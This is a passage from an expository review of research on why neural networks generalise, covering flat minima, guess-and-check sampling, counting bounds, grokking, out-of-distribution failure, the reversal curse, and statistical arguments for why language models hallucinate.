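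In this example, rescaling can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp, but it can't bring the curvature below 2. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, use a similar limit to support part of the hypothesis. They study networks with one hidden layer, trained on data whose labels depend on only a few directions in the input. Some perfect fits generalise badly because their weights point in the wrong directions. For ReLU networks with $n$ training examples, these fits are at least about $\sqrt{n}$ times as sharp as the flattest fit, however they are rescaled. If the labels contain little noise and the network can closely represent the true function, all the flattest fits generalise. The theorem covers only one kind of data, and other researchers have built examples with different data in which the flattest fits generalise badly. It also doesn't show that SGD finds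 the flattest fits.

Another difficulty is that the large, flat minima gradient descent seems to find are not the best ones available. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on small and large parts of the same dataset, then compared them all using the loss for the small part alone. They estimated the size of each minimum by moving the weights in 500 random directions until the loss passed a threshold. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on little data sat in the largest minima and generalised worst. Networks trained on more data also fitted the small part, but they sat in much smaller minima and generalised far better. Fan and colleagues suggest that more data shrinks the poor minima faster than the good ones, until training can find the good ones.

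Flatness may be more informative alongside another measure. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, tested sixteen pairings of a sharpness measure with a measure of complexity, such as the size of the network's outputs. A network that scores lower than another on both should generalise better, and they counted how often this prediction failed. Earlier work had combined sharpness and complexity into a single score with limited success. Well-chosen pairs were good at predicting which networks would generalise better in most settings, but left some settings unexplained. Sharpness worked better when they measured it with larger changes to the weights than with tiny ones.

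### Guess and check

If the preference belongs to the network, it should appear even without gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a method called guess and check, which draws all the weights at random, keeps the network if it fits every training example, and otherwise draws again. Nothing guides the draws towards simple functions, so the method's success depends on the volume hypothesis, which says that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that generalise badly. Chiang and colleagues found that the guessed networks did about as well as trained ones, and concluded that the bias of stochastic gradient descent is only a secondary effect.

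Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found a flaw in it. They fitted 2,000 small image networks to 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8%. But those weights were unusually large and produced large outputs, so the loss became tiny as soon as every training picture was on the right side of the boundary between the digits. The loss then had almost no slope, and training stalled with the boundary still close to some of the pictures. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of such a network does not change which digit it predicts.

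In the corrected figures, the network still accounts for much of the accuracy. A coin toss would be right half the time, and random weights that happen to fit 16 pictures are right about 83% of the time. Gradient descent adds another 13 or 14 points. Chris Mingard and colleagues have distinguished why networks generalise at all from why some generalise better than others. Here the network seems to matter more for the first question and training for the second. However, the task has to be very easy, because too few random networks would fit the examples in a harder one. If random networks labelled pictures like coin tosses, one in 65,536 would fit 16 examples, and about one in $10^{15}$ would fit 50.

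### The counting argument

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that guess and check generalises under certain conditions. They suppose that a narrow network, the teacher, labels every input correctly, and that guess and check fits a wider network, the student, to those labels. Random weights make the student compute the teacher's function with some probability $\tilde p$. Someone could write down the whole sequence of guesses before seeing any data. The teacher's function would appear after about $1/\tilde p$ guesses, and it fits the data, so guess and check in effect picks from a list of about $1/\tilde p$ functions.

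A function that is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits $N$ independent examples with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. The chance that any bad function on the list fits them all is therefore at most about $e^{-\varepsilon N}/\tilde p$. To make the chosen function's error less than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$N > \frac{-\ln \tilde p + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

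The quantity $-\ln\tilde p$ replaces the description length used in the earlier bounds. It can be small for a very large student, because many weight settings compute the same function. Suppose both networks have 100 inputs and one hidden layer, with 5 hidden neurons in the teacher and 1,000 in the student. Each weight takes one of 256 values, including zero. To copy the teacher, the student needs the teacher's incoming weights on 5 of its hidden neurons, which fixes 500 weights. The student's 1,000 outgoing weights are also fixed, at the teacher's values for those 5 neurons and at zero for the other 995. The incoming weights of the other 995 neurons can take any value, because those neurons don't affect the output.

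So 1,500 of the student's 101,000 weights matter, and $-\ln\tilde p$ is at most $1{,}500 \times \ln 256$, or about 8,300. About 83,000 examples are then enough for an error below 10% with 95% confidence, compared with about 5.6 million if the bound counted every weight. No narrow network produces random labels, so the argument gives no useful guarantee for them, which is consistent with the random-label experiment.

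### Deep lifts

The argument relies on weights that take a limited set of values. If weights can be any real number, the probability of drawing exactly zero is zero, and so is $\tilde p$. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, remove this restriction for ReLU networks of any depth. They consider a large network with $W$ neurons in each of $D$ layers and weights between $-M$ and $M$, and a small one with $w$ neurons in each of $d$ layers that computes the true function closely. They then show how to build the small network into the large one in a vast number of ways:

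1. They extend the small network to $D$ layers with extra layers that pass its result along.
2. In each layer of the large network, $w$ neurons carry out the small network's computation. Their weights only need to lie close to the small network's weights, so each can vary within a short interval.
3. The other $W - w$ neurons receive biases (constants added to a neuron's input) close to $-M$ and only very small weights from the carrying neurons. Their inputs are therefore negative, and ReLU turns their outputs into zero.
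4. The weights that leave these silent neurons multiply zero, so they can take any value between $-M$ and $M$.

If $W$ is 1,000 and $w$ is 10, a middle layer has a million weights. The 990,000 that carry output from silent neurons can take any value, while the other 10,000 must stay within short intervals. These networks, the "deep lifts" of the small network, still fill only a tiny fraction of the space of all weight settings, but their volume should be compared with that of the large networks that fit the data and generalise badly. A network that is wrong on more than a share $t$ of inputs has at most an $e^{-tn}$ chance of fitting $n$ independent examples, so on average at most that fraction of the volume of such networks fits the data. The volume of the deep lifts does not shrink as $n$ grows, because all of them compute nearly the true function and so fit any correctly labelled data.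 With enough examples, the deep lifts therefore take up far more volume than the bad fits.

The number of confined weights is roughly $wWD$. Small errors in these weights can grow from layer to layer, so the intervals must be narrower for a deeper small network, which brings in a factor of $d$. With high probability, a large network drawn uniformly from all the fits has an error of at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{wdWD}{n}\right)$$

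where "error" means the share of new inputs on which the output misses the true value by more than a chosen tolerance, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. The theorem assumes independent inputs, correct labels and a small network that comes within half the tolerance on every possible input. If $w = 10$, $d = 3$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has more than nine million weights. Nobody needs to know the small network, because the bound applies to whichever one gives the best guarantee.

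Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to change $m$ of the $n$ training labels by a limited amount. The large network must fit these wrong labels, yet its error against the true function is at most $\tilde O(W(wD+m)d/n)$, provided that the inputs are sufficiently spread out, $M$ is large and the network has some spare width. In the proof, extra neurons produce a narrow spike at each changed example and leave the function unchanged elsewhere, so a fairly small network can fit the wrong labels and still be right almost everywhere. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, the bound levels off at roughly $W$ times that share, ignoring hidden factors. For a network 1,000 neurons wide, the bound is therefore informative only when well under one label in a thousand is wrong, which is far less noise than the random-label experiments used.

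### Width and depth

These theorems show that a network's structure can be enough for good generalisation, but they don't show that gradient descent is always unnecessary. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, found that whether it is needed depends on the network's shape. Their task is to recover a matrix, a grid of numbers, from fewer measurements than it has entries. In the experiments, they took 15 measurements of a 5 by 5 matrix of rank one, meaning that every row was a multiple of a single row. The network represents its answer as a product of matrices, one for each layer. It can fit the measurements with many matrices, but only a preference for low rank leads to the right one.

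Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check gets worse as the layers get wider, until it does no better than random weights that ignore the data. The entries of a very wide random product behave like independent random numbers, so fitting the measured part gives no information about the rest. Gradient descent from small starting weights provably recovers the matrix in a two-layer version of this task. As far as they know, this is the first proven case in which a network needs gradient descent to generalise. They also proved that guess and check approaches perfect generalisation as the network gets deeper, because a product of many random matrices is almost always close to rank one, so nearly every fit is a good one. The proof for depth assumes a rank-one target and no non-linear steps.

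The result for width is consistent with the counting arguments, whose guarantees also weaken as the student gets wider and eventually become empty for a fixed number of examples. It also agrees with the image experiments by Peleg and Hein, in which extra width helped SGD but left guess and check mostly unchanged. The evidence on depth conflicts. Extra depth made both methods worse in Peleg and Hein's experiments, but their training sets were tiny and they don't claim that the effect is general. Gradient descent therefore seems to contribute to generalisation in wide networks, while its importance in deep ones remains unclear.

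### Grokking

Grokking, which Power and colleagues described in 2022, is a sudden improvement on new cases long after a network has fitted its training data. A standard example is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. A network trained on 30% of them, about 3,830, soon gets all of these right but fails on the rest, so it has in effect stored a table. Much later, with no new data, it begins to get the other pairs right.

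Nanda and colleagues took such a network apart in 2023 and found that it had learned a rule based on trigonometry. The network turns each number $a$ into an angle, $2\pi ka/113$, for a few whole numbers $k$, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the angles for $a$ and $b$ with identities such as

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

and gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is essentially

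$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

When $c$ is the right answer, $a+b-c$ is 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1 and the score is at its maximum. For any other $c$, every cosine is lower. With a single $k$, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Using several values of $k$ widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 for one value usually scores much lower for another. The rule works equally well for pairs outside the training data.

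Varma and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2023 for why the network switches. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours whichever solution produces confident answers with the least total weight. A table needs more weight for every pair it stores, while the rule needs about the same amount however many pairs there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the table needs 1 unit of weight per pair and the rule needs 2,000 units in total. The table then needs less weight than the rule for 1,000 training pairs, but more for 3,830. The network learns the table first because gradient descent finds it faster, and weight decay then slowly moves the network to the rule. The trade-off between the background shortcut and the bird rule is of the same kind, but measured in bits instead of weight.

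The account predicts that a network trained on less than a critical amount of data, 2,000 pairs in this example, should keep the table however long it trains. It also predicts that a network that has learned the rule should lose it if training continues on fewer pairs than this. Varma and colleagues observed this reversal and called it "ungrokking". The preference depends on both the training procedure and the network, because weight decay favours the solution that needs less weight, and the network's structure determines how much weight the table and the rule each need.

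Grokking appears to conflict with the volume hypothesis. Fan and colleagues measured the minima during training on a similar task, addition modulo 97, and found that the network moved steadily from a flat minimum to a sharp one. If the rule takes up less volume than the memorised table, random guessing should find the table more often. However, they point out that there may be many small minima that generalise well, with a large combined volume.

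### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be to draw fits at random from a network of realistic size and compare them with fits that well-tuned gradient descent finds on the same data. If the random fits generalised as well at every width and depth, the preference would come mostly from the network. If they fell behind as networks widened, as the matrix experiments suggest, it would come mostly from the training procedure. Guess and check can't produce these random fits, because the compute it needs grows exponentially with the number of examples. Researchers would need a method that moves through the space of fits evenly, and evidence that it has done so. Estimating volume from random directions takes less compute, but a few unusually flat directions can dominate the estimate, and it covers only the region reachable in a straight line from one minimum.

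None of these experiments involved a large language model. A language model does not fit its training text perfectly, so researchers would have to change the comparison and sample weight settings that reach a given training loss. Buzaglo and colleagues show that their argument for classifiers still works when guess and check accepts some training errors, but nobody has a practical way to draw such samples for a model with billions of weights.

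## The view that networks fail once they leave their training data

A preference for simple functions determines how a network fills the gaps between its training examples. Whether the network also gives right answers far from those examples is a separate question, which the guarantees based on description length don't answer because they apply only to new cases from the training distribution. One influential view holds that networks succeed by recombining patterns that lie close to their training data. Further away, on this view, training hasn't constrained what the output says, so the network produces nonsense that is still fluent because nearly all the training text was fluent. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this view in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They call chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its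 answer, "a brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution.

The view is attractive because it explains both generalisation and hallucination. English spelling and the typical form of an organisation's name are common in web text, but "PGGB" hardly occurs, so a chatbot asked what it stands for should invent a correctly spelled name in the typical form. If the view is right, errors should also become more common as questions move away from the training data, which researchers can test.

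### Straight lines and false confidence

Simple ReLU networks are known to behave linearly far from their training data. Each neuron outputs either zero or a straight-line function of its input. As the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, every neuron eventually stays on or stays off, so the network's output becomes a sum of straight lines, which is itself a straight line. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the range of the training data. Straight lines fitted to their networks' predictions there explained more than 99% of the variation.

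Suppose a network learns $y = x^2$ from points between −2 and 2. The curve's slope at 2 is 4, so a network that continues at that slope outputs 4 + 4 × 8 = 36 at $x = 10$, where the right answer is 100. The networks that Xu and colleagues trained failed in this way on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They succeeded on linear functions, provided the training examples covered every direction from the origin. More specialised networks with the right non-linear step built into their structure also worked on larger problems than those in training, such as finding shortest paths in bigger graphs. Extrapolation therefore depends on whether the true pattern continues the way the network does, as well as on distance from the training data.

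Straight-line growth can also make a classifier very confident. A classifier computes a score $f_k$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_r e^{f_r}}$$

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that as an input moves away from the origin in almost every direction, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100%, under a condition that practically every trained network meets. For example, if two classes have scores $2t$ and $t$ at distance $t$ from the origin, the first gets a probability of 73% at $t = 1$ and 99.995% at $t = 10$. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, does not help because the gap between them still grows without limit. Radial basis function networks, an older design, have neurons that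 respond only near stored training points, and far from those points they give every class about the same probability. But the theorem for ReLU networks concerns inputs that grow without limit, and as Hein and colleagues note, pixel values in an image lie between 0 and 1.

### Falling back on a default answer

For inputs of ordinary size, networks often do something more cautious. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best answer a network could give without looking at the input:

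$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the right answer to training example $i$ and $L$ is the loss. For a classifier, $f^*$ is the share of each class in the training labels, so it gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 10%. The classifier becomes less confident on strange inputs, the opposite of what happens in the theorem by Hein and colleagues.

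Kang and colleagues measured how much a set of inputs differed from the training set by training a small classifier to tell the two apart. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could not distinguish them, and 1 means it always could. Across eight datasets of pictures and text, a higher score generally went with predictions closer to the default. This seems to happen because the weights in later layers respond mainly to the few combinations of features that training inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs produce other combinations, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on constants in the network, which add up to roughly $f^*$. Pictures deliberately altered to fool a network are an exception.

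Designers can use this tendency to make a network abstain. In one of the experiments, a network learned to predict the reward for each choice, which was 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for a blind guess is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network that falls back on its default predictions abstains.

Language models have a similar default, but it comes from a narrower set of examples. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which developers train a model on example answers. Some of those examples cover things outside the pretrained model's knowledge. The model has trouble learning which answer goes with each of these questions, but it can still lower its loss by learning what the answers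 look like. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and propose that the model repeats it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small language model, by changing only the answers to the unfamiliar fine-tuning questions. In the multiple-choice experiment, one model trained on unfamiliar questions whose right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and another on unfamiliar questions whose right answers were split equally between B and C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached half B and half C. In the trivia experiment, a model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions said "I don't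 know" more often instead. A third model trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions, and how often it said "I don't know" did not depend on familiarity.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning shapes what a model outputs when it lacks an answer, at least for short answers from a small model. It also suggests why hallucinations sound plausible. If the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples all had specific names and dates as answers, the best blind guess is another specific name or date. The "nonsense" in the original view then follows a pattern, which developers can partly choose.

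### The reversal curse

Some failures occur very close to the training data. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They used 30 facts in each order (name first or description first), with 30 paraphrases of each. When asked questions that contained the description, the largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, but its accuracy was essentially zero if the name had come first. In the latter case, the right name was no more probable than a random one. Models from the same family could easily make the reverse inference when the sentence was in the prompt.

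GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry on real facts. It could name the parent for 79% of the celebrity–parent pairs that Berglund and colleagues tested, but could name the child from the parent for only 33%. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This second test is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows in which order the training data presented the names.

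More training data has not removed the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that it persists after trillions of training tokens because text mentions many facts only rarely. A survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), still lists it as a fundamental failure. But *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used artificial facts to separate word order from meaning, and found that the models did understand inverse relations. Training on facts in both orders almost removed the gap. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, made a different change to the training data and raised a one-billion-weight model's accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 50%.

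These fixes may not teach the model a single fact that it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared methods that hide words in a sentence and train the model to restore them. The methods worked only if training made the model predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. The models appeared to store the two directions as separate entries.

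The reversal curse supports the idea that networks learn the predictions they practise, and not what follows from them. It is hard to explain with a theory based on distance from the training data, because a reversed question uses the same words as the training sentence and concerns the same fact, so most measures would place it very close to that data.

### Reasoning steps outside the training distribution

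Zhao and colleagues wanted to control how much the test data differed from the training data, so they built an artificial task using letter strings and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. They trained models from scratch to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate steps.

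| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Steps right | Answer right | Both right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as in the test | Same as in training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Replace–replace, replace–move, move–replace | Move–move | 100% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Replace–move | Move–replace | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the second row, the models had been trained on both operations but never on this combination, and they wrote correct steps followed by wrong answers. In the third row, they wrote the steps for the familiar combination, and the answers were right only because the order of these two operations doesn't matter. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in models of up to 3 billion weights that they trained from scratch and in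 two existing models, of 8 and 14 billion weights, that they fine-tuned on the task.

The experiment clearly shows that a model can produce fluent steps without sound reasoning. But training on only three combinations of two operations gives a model little pressure to learn a general rule for combining them, whereas a large language model trains on an enormous variety of tasks. The models also quickly learned to handle new combinations when these made up only about 0.015% of further training data. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models depend on having seen similar patterns. It could equally mean that the models had already learned most of what they needed.

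They also offer a bound on the error under a changed distribution:

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $n$ and $\delta$ mean the same as in the description-length bound. The distance $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of cases, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Once $\Delta$ reaches ½, the bound is at least $B$, which the loss can never exceed anyway. The bound therefore allows failure on an unseen combination but doesn't predict it. It also has no term for the complexity of the learned function, so it can only hold for a function chosen before seeing the training data. If it also held for functions fitted to that data, it would guarantee good test accuracy for the networks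 that memorised random labels.

### Why "interpolation" is the wrong word

People often put the view by saying that networks can interpolate but not extrapolate. In a standard geometrical definition, a network interpolates when a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs, which is the set of all their weighted averages. With two numbers per input, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the training points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that in this sense networks practically never interpolate. For points drawn evenly from a ball in $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is large, a new point is likely to lie inside the hull only if the number of training points exceeds about

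$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

For $d = 100$ this is about 11 trillion, and a small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions. Test pictures might fall inside the hull more often in a network's internal representation, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested random selections from the 512 numbers with which a pretrained image network represents each picture. With 10 of these numbers, 92% of CIFAR-10 test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures, compared with 21% for 20 numbers and 0% for 30.

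Image classifiers get most such pictures right, so lying outside the hull does not cause failure. This refutes the geometrical version of the view but not the broader one. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that all the test pictures lie outside the hull, but adds that the extrapolation is limited. A test photograph of a frog may be outside the hull and still resemble training frogs in every respect that matters. The view needs a definition of "near" that captures this resemblance.

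### New mathematics

Recent results in mathematics are the most serious challenge to the view. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro raised the best score from 19% to 31%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% for the model of that name. Epoch had corrected the problem set in the meantime, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

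OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to many of the problems, so its models might have had an unfair advantage. Epoch found no sign of one when it compared results on the Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 that OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 that Epoch kept back, though the difference is not statistically significant.

Problems that nobody has solved are a cleaner test, because training data can't contain their solutions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 open problems chosen from those associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. Epoch AI (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by late October, all after the models'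 training data ended. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research.

A defender of the view can reply that a new proof recombines known techniques, and that the training data contain a great deal of mathematics. This may be true, but if recombination can settle questions that mathematicians could not, networks are much less limited than the phrase "fluent nonsense" suggests. The results are less informative about reliability. Lean rejects every faulty proof, so a system can produce many false arguments before a correct one and still get full credit, whereas no such filter catches a wrong answer about a stranger's birthday.

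### Discoveries and errors from the same source

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) studied new correct answers and new false ones together. They fine-tuned two open models to propose a material's chemical formula from a description of its structure and properties. The training materials came from a November 2024 version of a database, and the test formulas first appeared in a September 2025 version. They counted a proposed formula as a discovery if it exactly matched one of these later formulas. They kept the training sets the same size and varied the share of examples whose combination of elements appeared only once.

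Models discovered more when this share was higher, and the same was true in a second task, which was to propose changes to DNA sequences. Greater variety in the training data does not fully explain this, because the effect remained when the researchers held the number of different element combinations fixed. For one of the models, they also tested unseen materials from the same 2024 database as the training examples, and discoveries and hallucinations both rose.

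Their theory explains why the two can rise together. Some unseen statements are plausible given the training data but not certain. If the ones that a model generates have an average probability $\gamma$ of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations among them is

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.2$, the model makes one discovery for every four hallucinations. Training only on DNA sequences gave much poorer results on materials, which fits the view that models need training data close to the task. But within a single field, correct and false novelties came from the same region, so distance from the training data did not distinguish the two.

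### A distance that predicts failure

Models also hallucinate on ordinary questions, such as how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" or when someone was born. In the trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues, all the test questions came from the same source as the fine-tuning questions, yet the models got some right and invented answers to others. A defender of the view could reasonably reply that a question about an obscure person, like the one about PGGB, is far from the training data despite its common wording. But this makes the view hard to test unless "far" is defined independently of whether the model gets the answer wrong.

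None of the existing measures does this. Almost every test input lies outside the convex hull, including those that networks get right. The classifier in Kang and colleagues' 2023 study compares whole datasets and was not designed to assess a single question. Calculating the distance $\Delta$ requires knowledge of the training distribution, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge makes it hard to estimate for commercial models. The trivia experiment measured unfamiliarity by counting the pretrained model's wrong answers in 12 attempts, so its measure requires knowing the right answer in advance and is itself a count of failures.

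A useful measure would estimate how far each question is from the training data before anyone checked the answer, using only the question, the model and that data. Researchers could then test whether models make more errors on new questions that are farther away, including reversed facts and ordinary requests for names and dates. The Pythia models would be a good place to start because their training data are public.

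## The view that arbitrary facts cannot be inferred from patterns

No pattern in a training set can reveal a stranger's birthday, however many other birthdays the set contains. We can therefore explain why a model will fail on such questions without measuring how far they lie from the training data. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary and contrast them with systematic facts such as 17 < 252,395, which follow from a rule that a model can learn from other examples. They argue that a model that predicts text well will generate false statements about arbitrary facts at a rate one can estimate from the training data, even if every sentence in those data is true.

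The main example given for this view is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", and a model that has learned what people write about lunch will do so. But if the model writes whole sentences like this one, nearly all of them will be false.

Kalai and colleagues opened their 2025 preprint with a simpler case, in which they asked a DeepSeek model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. The preprint and the later *Nature* article extend the 2024 argument to questions, abstentions and other kinds of error.

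### Using a language model as a classifier

A language model gives every text a probability, so anyone can use it to sort true statements from false ones by accepting those with a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly this way must also generate errors. They start with a finite set of plausible statements, divided into valid statements $V$ and errors $E$. The training distribution $p$ contains only valid statements. The model's distribution is $\hat p$, and its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the probability that a statement it generates is in $E$.

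The sorting test is half valid statements, drawn from $p$, and half errors, picked evenly from $E$. The classifier accepts a statement $x$ if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. Its misclassification rate is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Theorem 1 of the *Nature* article is

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

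Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, and $T$ is the set of statements the classifier accepts. The term $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$ is the gap between how often the model generates accepted statements and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The proof considers the classifier's two possible mistakes:

- **Accepting an error.** Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. If the classifier accepts it, the model generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much.
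- **Rejecting a valid statement.** Suppose the rejected valid statements make up a share $m$ of the training distribution, and so $m/2$ of the test. The training distribution contains no errors, so it gives all rejected statements together a probability of $m$, and the model gives them at least $m - \delta$. At most $|V|/|E|$ of this can belong to valid statements, because there are at most $|V|$ of them with a probability of at most $1/|E|$ each. The remainder, at least $m - |V|/|E| - \delta$, belongs to errors.

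Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

For example, suppose the training distribution states the birthdays of 100 people equally often, and the training data cover 50 of them. There are 100 valid statements and 36,400 errors. The model gives each of the 50 known birthdays its correct probability of 1%, and spreads the other 50% evenly over the 365 dates for each of the other 50 people. Each of those 18,250 statements gets a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400. The classifier therefore accepts the 50 known birthdays and rejects everything else, including 50 true birthdays that make up 25% of the test. Because $\delta$ is zero, the theorem puts the model's error rate at 49.7% or more. The actual rate is 49.9%, since half of the model's statements are guesses about the other 50 people, and 364 out of every 365 of those guesses are false.

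### Spelling, letter counting and birthdays

The theorem is useful because statisticians already understand why classifiers fail. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with three kinds of statement, one of which concerns spelling. Spelling follows regularities that recur throughout the training data, so a good model can learn to accept "Greetings" and reject "Greatings". Its misclassification rate is therefore low, and the theorem does not imply that it must make errors.

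Letter counting also follows a rule, but a model may be badly suited to learning it. Kalai and colleagues compare this to separating the inside of a circle from the outside with a straight line. They say a language model probably miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" because it received the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the first model's mistake was not due to missing information.

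A poor model design can force errors. For example, a trigram model, an older type, predicts each word from only the two words before it. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The last two words are "out of" in both cases, so the model must give "her" the same probability both times. If that probability is 70%, the model is wrong 30% of the time in the "She" sentence and 70% of the time in the "He" sentence. The average error rate is 50%, whatever the probability.

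Birthdays follow no pattern that a classifier could learn. "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" look equally plausible, but in the article's example only the first is true. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, no classifier can recognise the correct date, whatever its architecture.

### Estimating what the data leave out

Predicting the error rate requires knowing how often such missing facts come up. Nobody can count absent facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often they come up, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 12 species appear in her notes exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that her next sighting will be a new species is 12/100, or 12%.

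To see why, pick one of the 100 sightings at random and set it aside. The chance that its species does not occur among the other 99 is exactly 12%, because this happens only if the sighting is one of the 12 singletons. If the sightings are independent draws from the same source, the one set aside is no different from a new one. In general, let species $i$ have probability $q_i$ and let there be $N$ sightings. The expected probability of the unseen species, called the missing mass, and the expected share of singletons are

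$$\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^N \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{N-1}$$

The two sums differ by at most $1/N$. The estimate doesn't require knowing the number of species or their probabilities. For a large sample, it is also almost always close to the true value. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a version that allows abstentions, that with a million training examples the estimate is within about 1.1 percentage points of the true value with 99% probability.

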